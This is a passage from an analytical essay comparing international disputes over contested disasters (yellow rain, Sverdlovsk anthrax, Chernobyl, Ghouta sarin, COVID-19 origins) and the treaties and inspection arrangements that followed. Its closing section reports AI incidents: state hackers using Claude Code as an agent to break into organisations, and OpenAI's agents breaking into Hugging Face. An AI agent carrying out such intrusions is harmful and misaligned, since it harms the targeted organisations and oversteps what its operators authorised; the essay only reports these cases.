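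But the Soviet Union and its allies opposed the resolution, so its authority remained in dispute. When Iran asked for help against Iraqi chemical attacks, the Secretary-General didn't rely on the resolution and sent four specialists on his own authority in March 1984. Within two weeks they reported that aerial bombs had delivered mustard gas and the nerve agent tabun. Iran wanted the specialists there, controlled the territory and could show them patients with fresh injuries. In Laos, by contrast, the alleged victims were refugees, and the government they accused controlled the sites.

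Further missions followed during the war, and opposition to a standing arrangement weakened. Mikhail Gorbachev's government was also becoming more willing to accept inspection. On 30 November 1987 the Assembly adopted resolution 42/37 C without a vote. According to UNODA's *Key Documents for the Secretary-General’s Mechanism for Investigation of Alleged Use*, the resolution asked the Secretary-General to investigate reports from any member state of possible chemical, biological or toxin weapons use, develop technical guidelines and keep lists of experts. These were essentially the provisions of 1982, which Bulgaria had called a dangerous precedent but which it and its allies now let through.

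The Security Council also encouraged prompt investigations in resolution 620, adopted on 26 August 1988, six days after the ceasefire between Iran and Iraq. The resolution committed the Council to consider measures if anyone used chemical weapons again, and its preamble referred to the findings of the UN missions in that war. In 1990 the General Assembly endorsed detailed guidelines, and the arrangement became known as the Secretary-General's Mechanism.

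The yellow rain dispute shaped most of the design of the UN Secretary-General's mechanism for investigating alleged use of chemical and biological weapons, but it was the Iran-Iraq war that led states to agree to it. The war was probably more important, because the missions to Iran went ahead without resolution 37/98 D, while the resolution alone had failed to win over the states whose cooperation mattered most.

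The Mechanism still exists, but it has no permanent inspectors, only a list of experts and laboratories that governments have nominated. Since 1997 a separate organisation has handled most chemical cases, and UNODA's *Secretary-General’s Mechanism for Investigation of Alleged Use of Chemical and Biological Weapons* describes the Mechanism as the only international means of investigating alleged biological weapons use. The yellow rain charge, though largely mistaken, thus contributed to a useful institution. But the Mechanism covers only alleged use, so it would not have applied to Sverdlovsk, where the accusation was that a laboratory had kept anthrax for weapons and let it escape.

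### Consultations and data exchanges

At the second review conference of the Biological Weapons Convention, in September 1986, a Soviet official, Dr Antonov, told delegates his government's version of the Sverdlovsk outbreak. Until shortly before then, Moscow had refused to discuss the outbreak in detail, calling it an internal matter of public health. The conference set out how a consultative meeting should work and agreed on the first regular exchanges of information between members. States would share data on research centres and on outbreaks of disease "and similar occurrences caused by toxins", publish more of their research and encourage contacts between scientists.

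The item on outbreaks was likely a response to Sverdlovsk. The mention of toxins may reflect yellow rain, but that link is less certain. When American and Soviet scientists met in Moscow that October, the Americans called the outbreak "corrosive of confidence" because the Soviet side had been so slow to provide information, according to a summary by the National Academy of Sciences (1986). A duty to report unusual outbreaks addressed that complaint. Still, a treaty about disease has other reasons to include such a duty, and we can't tell from the wording alone where it came from.

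The exchange would not have settled the original dispute, because each government writes its own report. In 1979 the Soviet Union could have reported an outbreak caused by bad meat, as its medical journals did the next year. The consultation procedure was too slow to preserve much evidence. The version that the 1991 conference confirmed gave states up to 60 days after a request to hold the formal meeting. If a state had requested one on 11 April 1979, when doctors in Sverdlovsk identified anthrax, the deadline would have been 10 June, almost four weeks after the last known patient fell ill.

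The data exchange produced one useful admission. In October 1987 the Soviet Union declared a military microbiology institute with facilities in four places, including Sverdlovsk. In July 1988 the US State Department sent its Moscow embassy a cable, *Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention* (1988), with instructions to request maps and ask whether the Sverdlovsk site was in or near "Military Cantonment 19". The declaration had given American diplomats a specific facility to ask about, but a declared defensive laboratory was legal. The department also complained in the cable that Soviet doctors had told American scientists more in private talks than Moscow had told Washington in an official report of two and a half pages.

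The United States had its own doubts about inspection. At the October 1986 meeting, a Soviet Foreign Ministry official said he was surprised that Americans had responded negatively to Soviet proposals for legally binding verification. His government was running a huge banned biological weapons programme, so the offer may have been propaganda, or he may not have known about the programme. Several members of the Soviet delegation had heard about the Sverdlovsk dispute only while preparing for the meeting. Lederberg explained to them that verification was technically difficult because a plant for making a biological weapon could be small, and vaccine work needed much the same equipment and skills as weapons work.

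At the third review conference, in September 1991, members expressed concern at statements that compliance was "subject to grave doubt in certain cases", but didn't name the cases. They recorded that efforts since 1986 had not resolved the problem. They expanded the data exchange to cover vaccine plants and past weapons programmes, promised timely answers to specific concerns, and agreed to cooperate with investigations by the Secretary-General. They also set up a group of government experts to examine whether inspections could distinguish permitted from prohibited work. Confirmation of the Sverdlovsk leak could not have prompted this step, because no outside scientist had yet seen the preserved tissue from there.

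### Pasechnik, Alibek and the statement of 1992

By 1991 the American and British governments had better evidence of a Soviet biological weapons programme than the Sverdlovsk accident. In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed an institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain during a business trip to France. He described how Biopreparat, which looked like a civilian drug and vaccine enterprise, was developing biological weapons at a network of sites. Analysts had to infer a programme from the accident at Sverdlovsk, but Pasechnik was a senior manager describing his own work, and he could tell them where the laboratories were and what people did in them.

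In 1990 President George Bush and the British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, both raised Pasechnik's information privately with Gorbachev. In January 1991 American and British specialists visited several Biopreparat sites. Their hosts obstructed them and still denied an offensive programme, but what the visitors saw strengthened their suspicions. The visits came fifteen months after Pasechnik's defection, whereas no Western official had got inside Compound 19 in the eleven years since the first question about Sverdlovsk.

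The comparison is imperfect because the Soviet Union was weaker and more open in 1991 than in 1980, and Gorbachev wanted Western help. Keeping the charge private also made it easier for him to respond without public humiliation. But the visits were to sites that Pasechnik's information had made important, and they are hard to explain by anything scientists had learned about Sverdlovsk.

In April 1992, after the Soviet collapse, Boris Yeltsin decreed an end to the offensive programme. A month later he told a newspaper that the military had caused the outbreak. Russia then declared an offensive programme that had lasted until March 1992, using the form that the 1991 conference had created for past weapons work. American and British officials thought the declaration was incomplete.

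That September the three governments issued a joint statement on biological weapons. Russia said it had ended offensive research, cut the staff of its military biological programmes by half and closed the department responsible for the offensive work. It agreed to admit visitors to non-military biological sites at any time, with protection for commercial secrets, and the three countries would later arrange reciprocal visits to military sites. Yeltsin had also ordered an investigation of the Institute of Ultrapure Biological Preparations in St Petersburg, in response to British and American concerns. This was Pasechnik's institute in the former Leningrad, so his influence on the statement is about as well documented as such influence can be.

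Visits to civilian sites in all three countries followed in 1993 and 1994. The governments never agreed on terms for visiting military sites, and the process lapsed within a few years. Foreigners therefore saw parts of Biopreparat but none of the army laboratories, including the one the anthrax had escaped from.

Ken Alibek, also of Biopreparat, reached the United States later in 1992, too late to influence the September statement. He had visited American facilities with a Soviet delegation in December 1991 and, according to Zanders, realised there that what he had heard at home about a secret American weapons programme was untrue. His account added much to Pasechnik's, but the public learned little of it until he testified to Congress in 1998 and published a memoir in 1999. By then the trilateral visits had stopped. Alibek probably did more to raise concern in Washington about defending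 against biological attack than to change the treaty.

The scientific confirmation of the leak had even less visible effect on policy. The pathologists published their findings in March 1993, and Meselson's team published its map of the victims in November 1994. Members of the Convention had already agreed in September 1994 to negotiate a legally binding protocol. The confirmation settled an argument among scientists and corrected the record, but the American and British governments had already accepted most of what it showed, and Yeltsin's admission had not depended on it.

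Sverdlovsk may still have helped indirectly. The outbreak was one reason intelligence officers already suspected a programme, and that suspicion may have made them less likely to dismiss Pasechnik's extraordinary story when he defected. But they had suspected a programme since 1980 without getting anyone into a laboratory, and Pasechnik's evidence achieved that about a year after he gave it.

### The inspection protocol and its failure

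The group that began work under the 1994 decision tried to write rules for declarations, visits and investigations. These rules would have given the Convention the inspection system it lacked during both disputes. Disarmament Diplomacy's *Fourth Biological Weapons Convention Review Conference* (1996) reports that the fourth review conference endorsed intensified work on the text.

The next year a Cuban complaint tested the existing procedure. Cuba accused the United States of releasing a crop pest, *Thrips palmi*, from an aircraft that crossed the island in October 1996. The United States said the pilot had released smoke to mark his position for another plane. At the consultative meeting in August 1997 Cuba asked for an investigation, which the United States opposed because it considered its explanation sufficient. Twelve states later sent observations. The British chairman reported in December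 that the technical complexity of the case and the passage of time had prevented a definite conclusion, and that this underlined the need for a protocol.

Zanders thinks the meeting managed the conflict quite well, since both governments let the matter rest. It was less successful at finding out what had happened. Nobody requested an independent genetic analysis of the insects, which might have shown where they came from. The United States had complained for years that Moscow expected others to accept its word about Sverdlovsk. Now that the United States was the accused, it was content to offer its own explanation without outside investigators, though the Cuban charge was much weaker than the one about Sverdlovsk.

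In July 2001 George W. Bush's administration rejected the draft protocol. American officials argued that inspectors would be unlikely to catch a determined cheat and might expose commercial secrets and work on biological defence. The fifth review conference met that November and December. Less than two hours before the conference was due to close, the United States proposed ending the negotiating group's mandate, and the 91 countries present suspended the conference for a year to keep it from failing outright. The Acronym Institute, a British disarmament organisation, reported that both the proposal and its timing had angered other delegations.

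Supporters and opponents of inspection could both cite the Soviet case. The programme had grown for years under a treaty without inspectors, which suggests that the treaty needed them. But Soviet officials also misled specialists who visited their laboratories in 1991, which suggests that short visits might miss a great deal and give false reassurance. The American objections in 2001 concerned the draft itself and what inspectors might see in the United States, so it does not follow that Sverdlovsk decided the outcome.

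Members went back to annual meetings without negotiating on inspections. In 2022, Russia accused the United States and Ukraine of illegal work in Ukrainian laboratories. It used the same procedure as Cuba to request a consultative meeting, which ended without agreement. The UN's disarmament office had already told the Security Council three times that it knew of nothing to support the charge. According to Zanders, Russia presented as classified many documents that had been public for years. The consultation procedure now had to work when an accuser's evidence was poor, as well as when an accused government might be hiding something.

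That dispute was still recent when the ninth review conference met from 28 November to 16 December 2022. *The Final Document of the Review Conference and some reflections* (CBW Events, 2023) describes how delegates dropped their usual article-by-article review of the treaty because they couldn't agree on what the review should say. But they set up the working group that is now discussing verification, and the final document (in CBW Magazine's *Ninth Review Conference of the States Parties to the Convention*, 2022) was the first in two decades to reopen that subject for sustained work.

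The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) was circulating by October 2025. It restates the group's task of recommending a mechanism to help members cooperate on the peaceful uses of biology, which many developing countries want alongside any new compliance duties. The group had not finished by August 2026, and the Convention still had no inspectors.

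## Three comparison cases: Chernobyl, Ghouta and COVID-19

In the disputes over Sverdlovsk and yellow rain, the accused governments kept investigators away from the sites that held the evidence. After the Chernobyl nuclear accident of 1986 and the sarin attack on Ghouta, near Damascus, in 2013, the Soviet and Syrian governments could not control important evidence, and other governments agreed on treaties or binding measures within months. COVID-19 is closer to Sverdlovsk because many of the records that might explain its origin have stayed in China, and its origin was still unresolved in late 2026.

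### Chernobyl: an accident that crossed the border

At 1.23 a.m. on 26 April 1986, a reactor at the Chernobyl nuclear power plant in Soviet Ukraine exploded during a safety test. The authorities evacuated Pripyat, the nearby town where most of the plant's workers lived, about 36 hours later. They did not tell the rest of the country or other governments.

On Monday morning a worker's shoes set off a radiation alarm at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden, some 1,100 km from Chernobyl. The managers first suspected a leak at their own plant, but other stations in Scandinavia were also detecting fallout. The fallout contained caesium-134, which reactors produce in quantity and nuclear bombs hardly produce at all, and the wind had been blowing from the south-east. Swedish diplomats asked in Moscow whether there had been an accident, and Soviet officials said they knew of none. At nine that evening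 Soviet television broadcast a statement of a few sentences, saying that an accident had damaged a reactor at Chernobyl, victims were receiving help, and the government had set up a commission.

The Soviet government admitted the nuclear accident at Chernobyl in less than three days, while it was still blaming bad meat for the deaths in Sverdlovsk. It probably admitted the accident so quickly mainly because radioactive dust had reached Sweden, where the KGB couldn't confiscate the evidence as it could with hospital records in Sverdlovsk.

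An earlier Soviet accident supports this explanation. In September 1957, a tank of nuclear waste exploded at the Mayak plutonium plant, in the same region of the Urals as Sverdlovsk. The significant fallout landed inside the Soviet Union, and the government didn't acknowledge the accident until 1989. Medvedev, the émigré biochemist who later wrote about Sverdlovsk, had described it in a British magazine in 1976, but he had no samples.

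Two other things made the 1986 accident easier to admit. Mikhail Gorbachev had been in power for a year and had promised more openness, although this can't have counted for much in the first days, when officials said nothing until the Swedes asked. Running a nuclear reactor also broke no treaty, whereas a leak from Compound 19 raised the question of why an army laboratory held so much anthrax.

The admission covered the event but not its scale or its full cause. The May Day parade in Kyiv, about 100 km from the plant, went ahead without a warning to the public, and Gorbachev didn't speak about the accident on television until 14 May. In June the health ministry classified the clean-up workers' radiation doses and treatment results. Soviet newspapers didn't publish detailed maps of the fallout until 1989.

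In August 1986 a Soviet delegation gave a long account of the Chernobyl accident to a meeting of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna. Its frankness impressed foreign experts. The delegation put most of the blame on the operators, who had broken rules and switched off safety systems. It said much less about a fault in the control rods, which operators lower into the core to slow the reaction. Each rod had a section of graphite below the part that absorbed neutrons. When operators lowered a fully raised rod, the graphite first pushed water out of the bottom of the core. Water absorbs more neutrons than graphite does, so the emergency shutdown briefly raised the power there. Soviet engineers had seen this happen at a plant in Lithuania in 1983. The IAEA's safety advisers accepted most of the Soviet account in 1986 and did not put much more of the blame on the design until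 1992.

Countries agreed on treaties without waiting for that. A special session of the IAEA's General Conference, held on 24–26 September, adopted the notification convention, according to the text in the IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986). It opened for signature on 26 September, exactly five months after the explosion, and took effect on 27 October. A country whose nuclear accident could spread dangerous radiation across a border must report the accident's time, place and nature to the IAEA and to the countries at risk. A second convention, adopted at the same session, sets out how countries can ask for and offer help. The Soviet Union signed both. The notification convention now has 136 parties, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*.

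Governments could move this fast without agreeing on the control rods because the remedy depended only on facts that nobody disputed by then. An accident had happened, and the neighbours had learned of it from their own instruments. The Soviet Union also gave up little by signing, since neither convention provides for inspections. A government that wants to hide an accident can still fail to report it, although it would now be breaking a treaty. The duty to report covers only reactors, fuel and waste facilities and certain other uses of radioactive material. Reporting other accidents, such as those with nuclear weapons, is voluntary.

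The concealed fault mattered most to people who lived near other reactors of the same type. Soviet engineers modified those reactors over the next few years, while officials kept blaming the operators in public. The false account probably did less damage to safety than one might expect, because the people who had to fix the fault already knew about it.

### Ghouta: agreement on the weapon but not on the user

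Early on 21 August 2013, during the Syrian civil war, rockets hit opposition-held suburbs in the Ghouta area around Damascus. Estimates of the death toll ranged from a few hundred to the 1,429 that the US government claimed. Many of the dead had no visible wounds, and videos of victims convulsing and struggling to breathe were online within hours. Syrian state media at first denied that there had been a chemical attack. Syria and its ally Russia then blamed the rebels, who they said wanted to provoke Western intervention.

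A United Nations team had arrived in Damascus three days before the attack. Syria had asked for an investigation of a March incident that it blamed on rebels, and other governments had reported incidents that they blamed on Syria. The team worked under the Secretary-General's Mechanism, a procedure that came out of the yellow rain dispute and the Iran-Iraq war. Because the Syrian government had itself asked for inspectors, it would have been awkward to refuse them when it was accused of this attack. It gave permission on 25 August, and the team visited the suburbs between 26 and 29 August.

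Sarin evaporates and breaks down quickly, but it leaves distinctive products in soil and attaches to proteins in the blood, where laboratories can detect it for weeks. The inspectors chose which survivors to test, took the samples themselves and had more than one laboratory analyse them. None of this had happened when refugees handed American officials leaves from Laos. The samples came from an area that the Syrian government didn't control, so the rebels could have tampered with the sites. The inspectors noted that people had arrived carrying suspected munitions, so someone might have moved evidence. But it would be very hard to fake sarin in the blood of dozens of survivors.

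The United Nations (2013) published the team's report on 16 September, 26 days after the attack. *‘Clear and convincing’ evidence of chemical weapons use in Syria* (UN News, 2013) reported that the inspectors had found "clear and convincing evidence" of sarin. They concluded that surface-to-surface rockets had carried it. Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon told the Security Council that the attack was a war crime, according to RFE/RL. Hardly any government disputed the use of sarin after that.

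The report did not identify who had fired the rockets, as Asharq Al-Awsat noted. The Secretary-General had asked the team only to find out whether chemical weapons had been used. The report gave the directions from which two of the rockets had come, and outside analysts plotted these as lines on a map that crossed at a Syrian army base. Two American weapons specialists, Richard Lloyd and Theodore Postol, later calculated that one type of rocket could fly only about 2 km, much less than the distance from the base. Their calculation cast doubt on the analysts' reconstruction but didn't show that the rebels were responsible.

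Governments agreed on what to do before the inspectors reported. On 31 August President Barack Obama said he had decided to attack Syrian military targets and would ask Congress to approve. On 9 September Russia proposed that Syria hand over its chemical weapons instead, and Syria quickly accepted. On 14 September the United States and Russia agreed on a timetable, and Syria submitted its accession to the Chemical Weapons Convention. The inspectors' report came out two days later. On 27 September, 37 days after the attack, the Security Council unanimously adopted resolution 2118, which made the plan binding.

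The settlement dealt with the weapons but did not assign guilt. In the resolution, the Council condemned the attack of 21 August and said that those responsible should be held to account, without naming them. It barred Syria from using, making or keeping chemical weapons. The United States could support this as a response to a Syrian crime, Russia could support it without conceding that Syria had committed one, and Syria could give up its weapons while denying that it had used them. Birkland wrote of American legislation that some ambiguity leaves room for compromise, and his point also applies here to an accused government.

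The timing suggests that the threat of force mattered more than the laboratory results. Syria had refused to join the Convention for two decades, then agreed within two weeks of Obama's announcement. The threat was weaker than it looked, since the British parliament had voted against taking part and Congress might well have done the same, so a way out suited Washington too. Russian pressure on Syria must also have mattered, though nobody can say how much of it depended on the threat. The deal came before the inspectors' findings, so they can't explain it, but they probably helped to make the Council's vote unanimous.

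Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and the last of them left the country in June 2014. Removing that much nerve agent and raw material from a war zone was an achievement. But Syria hadn't declared everything, and chemical attacks continued, at first mostly with chlorine, which has too many ordinary uses to confiscate. On 4 April 2017, sarin killed more than 80 people in the town of Khan Shaykhun.

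In 2015 the Security Council created a joint investigation with the power to name users of chemical weapons. In October 2017 the investigators said they were confident that the Syrian government was responsible for the attack on Khan Shaykhun. Russia rejected the finding and vetoed the renewal of the investigators' mandate. Under resolution 2118, the Council was supposed to impose measures on Syria if it broke the ban, but that required another vote, which Russia could also block. The United States had fired missiles at a Syrian air base three days after the attack, without waiting for any finding.

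In June 2018 members of the Chemical Weapons Convention voted by 82 to 24 to let the treaty's organisation, the OPCW, identify who had used chemical weapons. Its investigators later attributed several attacks to the Syrian air force, including one on Douma in April 2018 that killed 43 people. The report on Douma came out in January 2023. Members had suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021, but its government stayed in power until rebels overthrew it in December 2024. The OPCW has since said there may be more than 100 sites in Syria linked to chemical weapons.

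Governments could take away weapons without agreeing on who had used them. But to punish the next attack, or deter it by threatening punishment, they would have to be able to agree on who was responsible.

### COVID-19: two explanations of the same outbreak

Doctors in Wuhan, China, reported the first cases of an unfamiliar pneumonia in December 2019. The disease, COVID-19, has caused more than 7 million reported deaths, and the World Health Organization (WHO) estimates the true toll at 20 million or more. The dispute is about how the virus, SARS-CoV-2, first reached people, not whether the pandemic happened or whether the virus causes the disease.

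In 2021 WHO set up SAGO, an advisory group of 27 scientists, to examine the origins of COVID-19. WHO published its findings on 27 June 2025 as *Independent assessment of the origins of SARS-CoV-2*. The group concentrated on two explanations. One was that the virus spread naturally to people from bats, either directly or through another animal. The other was that someone caught it through research, while collecting samples in the field or through a laboratory safety failure.

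The natural explanation has precedents. The virus behind the 2003 SARS outbreak also had ancestors in bats and probably reached people through civets sold in markets, and people catch the related MERS virus from camels. In Wuhan, many of the earliest known patients had worked at or visited the Huanan seafood market, which also sold live wild animals. Many of those without a known link to the market lived near it. Swabs from the market contained genetic material from several species that might have carried the virus. Researchers have also found two early lineages of the virus, which suggests that it may have entered humans twice, as one might expect if the source was a trade in infected animals.

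But nobody has found an infected animal from the market. The virus's closest known relatives, found in bats in China and Laos, are too different to be its direct source. The advisory group concluded that the market had helped to spread the virus but couldn't tell whether the outbreak had started there or an infected person had brought the virus in.

Advocates of the laboratory explanation note that the outbreak began in the same city as the Wuhan Institute of Virology, one of the world's main centres for research on bat coronaviruses. US intelligence agencies have reported that some of the institute's researchers probably worked without adequate precautions, and that several fell ill in the autumn of 2019 with symptoms that fitted either COVID-19 or an ordinary seasonal illness. Advocates also point to the furin cleavage site, a short feature of the virus's surface protein that helps it enter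 human cells. In 2018 the American organisation EcoHealth Alliance, which worked with the institute, sought funding for a project that included adding such sites to bat coronaviruses. The funder rejected the application, and nobody has produced evidence that anyone did the work.

The biggest gap in this explanation is that no one has shown that any laboratory in Wuhan had SARS-CoV-2 or a close enough ancestor before the outbreak. The furin site is weak evidence, since similar ones occur naturally in other coronaviruses. The advisory group found no scientific support for deliberate manipulation over natural evolution, although it acknowledged that biology alone couldn't refute manipulation. A leak wouldn't require manipulation, because an unmodified virus from a bat could have infected a researcher.

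### Why the known facts leave room for disagreement

The most commonly cited evidence for a laboratory origin of COVID-19 is that the outbreak began in a city with a leading coronavirus laboratory, and for an animal origin, that the early cases clustered around a market with live wild animals. A calculation with made-up numbers shows how these two facts can offset each other.

Suppose that a natural outbreak would have had a 1 in 40 chance of starting in Wuhan rather than in some other city, while an outbreak caused by the institute would almost certainly have started there. That gives a likelihood ratio of about 40 in favour of a laboratory accident. Now suppose that, after an accident, there was a 1 in 40 chance that the first cases noticed would centre on a wildlife market, while this would be almost certain if the market was the source. Taken together, the two facts give

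40 × 1/40 = 1

and leave the odds exactly where they began. Someone who thought natural outbreaks far more common than laboratory accidents would still favour a natural origin.

Small changes in the assumptions can reverse which origin is more likely. A busy market is a good place for any virus to spread, and doctors who already suspected the market may have looked harder for cases nearby. If these effects raise the second probability to 1 in 10, the combined ratio is 40 × 1/10 = 4 in favour of an accident. But Wuhan is also a large city and a centre of trade and transport. If that raises the chance of a natural outbreak there to 1 in 10, the ratio is 10 × 1/40 = 1/4, or 4 to 1 in favour of a natural origin. Both adjustments are reasonable, and the public evidence doesn't determine how large either should be, so two well-informed people can disagree without either having made an obvious mistake.

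Finding an ancestor of the virus in the institute's freezers or in samples from a wildlife farm could shift the odds much further, because either discovery would be very hard to explain if the rival account were true.

### What China and other governments have withheld

An international team visited Wuhan in early 2021 for a joint study with Chinese scientists. The researchers called a laboratory origin "extremely unlikely" but thought it "possible" that the virus had arrived on imported frozen food. Staff at the institute assured the team that they had followed proper procedures, and nobody inspected the laboratory. Fortune (2021) reported that Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, the head of WHO, said he did not believe the assessment had been "extensive enough", and that the United States, Japan, the United Kingdom and ten other countries criticised the study.

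The Chinese government still holds that the virus came from abroad. In an April 2025 white paper, it said its part of the work was finished, blamed imported frozen goods and suggested other countries investigate their own laboratories. The advisory group had seen no new evidence for the frozen-food explanation since 2022.

According to WHO (2025), China has not shared hundreds of genetic sequences from early patients, detailed information about the animals sold in Wuhan's markets, or information about work and safety conditions at the city's laboratories. The Chinese government also refused the advisory group's request for staff health records, safety audits and interviews at the institute and at another Wuhan laboratory. The group also wanted to trace the market's animals to the farms that supplied them, and found no sign that anyone had done so thoroughly.

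Other governments also withheld evidence. The United States published assessments but did not give the group the intelligence behind them. Germany, whose foreign intelligence service reportedly favoured a laboratory accident, replied that its report wasn't finished. The group had no original raw data from any source and relied mainly on published research.

In early 2023 Chinese scientists put genetic sequences from the Huanan market on GISAID, an international database. Researchers in several countries downloaded them before access was restricted, according to WHO's *SAGO statement on newly released SARS-CoV-2 metagenomics data from China CDC* (2023). The Chinese government could not control those copies, just as the Soviet government could not control the dust that reached Sweden. Much of what outsiders know about the wildlife at the market comes from these files.

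China's secrecy does little to show whether COVID-19 came from a laboratory or from animals, although Soviet officials did hide a leak at Sverdlovsk. The Chinese government has withheld information about markets and farms as well as laboratories. It would have had reasons to hide the evidence in either case, because both explanations contradict its claim that the virus came from abroad. US analysts suggested in 2021 that Chinese officials might not know the answer themselves and might fear where an investigation could lead.

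The advisory group concluded that the available scientific evidence best supported a natural origin, but that it could neither confirm nor rule out a laboratory accident. Tedros said that "all hypotheses must remain on the table". The group's conclusion is a reasonable summary of uneven evidence. Scientists have published a great deal about bats, markets and viral genomes, but almost nothing is public about what the Wuhan laboratories were doing in late 2019. The balance of published research therefore partly reflects what governments allowed people to study.

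The group was divided. One member resigned two weeks before publication, and the members from China, Russia and Cambodia asked for their names to be left off the report. Another member objected in a footnote to evaluating a laboratory accident at all. Later, 23 of the original 27 members restated the group's main conclusion in a *Nature* article that the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *COVID's origins* partly reproduces.

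### Divided intelligence and a confident White House

American intelligence agencies have studied the question since 2020 without agreeing. All of them judge that nobody developed the virus as a weapon, and almost all judge that nobody genetically engineered it. They have split over the first infection as follows, according to WHO's summary of the earlier assessments and U.S. Right to Know's *Newly released U.S. intelligence memo reveals plans for independent COVID origins study*.

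| Assessment | Natural exposure | Laboratory or research accident | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Four agencies and the National Intelligence Council | FBI | Three agencies |
| June 2023 | Four agencies and the Council | FBI, Department of Energy | CIA and one other |
| January 2025 | Four agencies and the Council | FBI, Department of Energy, CIA | One other, by subtraction |

The CIA's change of position in January 2025 did little to settle where COVID-19 came from. Klepper (2025), in *The CIA believes COVID most likely originated from a lab*, reported that the agency had "low confidence" in its conclusion and had not based it on new intelligence. Counting how many agencies support each explanation is also misleading, because they study much of the same material and their conclusions aren't independent.

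A memo from October 2023 suggests that the search had stalled. According to Hart's *The Lab-Leak Memos*, a newsletter article that favours the laboratory explanation, the memo gives no plan of action for the first two gaps on the intelligence agencies' own list. The memo's writers did say that information showing a Chinese laboratory had held the virus or a close relative would be a significant factor.

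The Trump administration then went further than its agencies when the White House's *Lab Leak* (2025) presented a laboratory leak as the true origin of the virus. In June 2026 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) released a large set of documents under the title *Fauci Funded Wuhan Lab Research That Sparked COVID* and accused Anthony Fauci, the former head of the US infectious-disease institute, of influencing the agencies' assessments. Fauci had denied under oath that he took part in discussions with intelligence officials about viral research. Even if true, the accusation would explain why some analysts reached their conclusions but would not establish where the virus came from.

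Arguments over secret records continued through the autumn. In *Former CIA officer challenges secrecy over COVID origins records*, Kamb (2026) reported a retired CIA officer's claim that the government could release more of the intelligence reports on COVID's origins because they were still readable after redaction. Kamb writes for U.S. Right to Know, a campaign group that has sued for the files. As with yellow rain, officials have made a confident public charge while keeping part of the evidence secret.

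American officials also considered using the Biological Weapons Convention. On 29 December 2020 the State Department circulated a draft cable to China about consultations under Article V, which the United States could also have used over Sverdlovsk. The emails appear in Rational Ground's *A Paper Trail of Trying to Look Under Rocks*. No formal consultative meeting followed. The Convention was poorly suited to the case, because an accident during civilian research wouldn't by itself violate it.

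### What policymakers did without an answer

Governments took early precautions against both possible sources, animals and laboratories. China banned the trade in most wild land animals for food on 24 February 2020, and its new biosecurity law, which covers laboratories, took effect in April 2021. Both animals and laboratories have started outbreaks before, so either precaution could be worthwhile whatever caused this pandemic. The ban didn't require the Chinese government to admit that the market was the source.

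The main international response was the WHO Pandemic Agreement, which the World Health Assembly adopted on 20 May 2025, more than five years after the outbreak began. Its article on prevention commits countries to reducing both infections from animals and accidental releases from laboratories. The agreement gives WHO no power to inspect a laboratory, visit a farm or demand patient records. Investigators of a new outbreak in an uncooperative country would therefore have little more to work with than they had in Wuhan.

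The agreement isn't in force either. Countries postponed the hardest part, an annex on sharing dangerous pathogens and their genetic sequences in return for access to vaccines, tests and medicines. They can't ratify the agreement until they settle it, Deutschlandfunk's *Ebola-Epidemie im Kongo* (2026) reported. They missed their first deadline for the annex, in May 2026. Nine rounds of talks had failed to produce an agreed text by November, according to news.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen*, and more are planned for early 2027. Governments now aim to finish by May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). The United States, which left WHO in January 2026, is no longer part of the negotiations.

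In the latest talks on the annex, negotiators argued over how to distribute the benefits in a legally binding system and what laboratories would have to do. The virus's unresolved origin doesn't seem to be causing the delay. Many poorer countries had waited a long time for vaccines and wanted a guarantee before promising to share samples. They would have had that complaint whether the virus came from a market or a laboratory. Like the Chernobyl notification convention, the annex responds to how information and help were shared after the disaster rather than to its cause.

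The dispute may have had more effect on what the agreement leaves out. Proof of a laboratory leak would have strengthened the case for international inspection of high-risk research, and proof of a market origin the case for tighter control of wildlife farms. Without proof of either origin, negotiators could make general promises about both research and farms and avoid the burdensome details. But a clear answer might not have been enough to secure inspections, because many governments dislike them on principle, as the failure of the biological weapons protocol in 2001 showed.

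The suspicion of a leak has had more influence on research rules in the United States. In September 2023 the government barred the Wuhan Institute of Virology from American funding for ten years, partly because the institute had not handed over laboratory records. It could do this without proving what the records would have shown. On 5 May 2025 President Donald Trump ordered an end to federal funding for dangerous "gain-of-function" research in China and certain other countries, and a pause in such work elsewhere until officials had written a new policy. Here the term means research that alters a pathogen in ways that could make it spread more easily or cause worse disease. The White House linked the order to coronavirus research in Wuhan.

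The concern was older than the pandemic, however. The United States had paused funding for some of these experiments from 2014 to 2017, after work on bird flu and a series of accidents in American laboratories. COVID-19 gave the concern far more political force, and so did the administration's certainty about the virus's origin, even though its intelligence agencies remained divided.

American funding rules don't bind laboratories that use other money. In a study published in 2025, researchers at the Wuhan institute described growing a newly found bat coronavirus that can enter human cells. They used the second of four standard levels of laboratory safety, with some added protection, and the institute's own safety committee had approved the work. WHO's advisory group recommended that countries consider treating such viruses as a higher risk, but it couldn't require them to.

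## AI incidents of 2025 and 2026: who held the evidence and what was disputed

The company that built an AI system usually holds the records that could explain an incident. That company may be the accuser, as Anthropic was in November 2025 when it said that Chinese state hackers had used its model for espionage. Or it may be responsible for the damage, as OpenAI was in July 2026 when its AI agents broke into another company, Hugging Face. (An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks with tools such as a browser or a command line.) Developers mostly admitted these events, so the disputes were largely about what they left out and how they explained the rest.

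### Anthropic's charge of November 2025

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* on 13 November 2025. The company had detected the operation in mid-September and spent ten days working out its extent. It said that a group it called GTG-1002 had used Claude Code, its agent for programmers, to break into computer networks and collect data with little human supervision. The group had targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic had confirmed "a handful of successful intrusions".

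In a shorter summary, Anthropic said it had "high confidence" that the group was Chinese and state-sponsored, but it gave no grounds for that confidence in either document. *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025), a New York Times article republished in The Star, pointed out that Anthropic also didn't disclose how it had become aware of the attack or which organisations the hackers had targeted.

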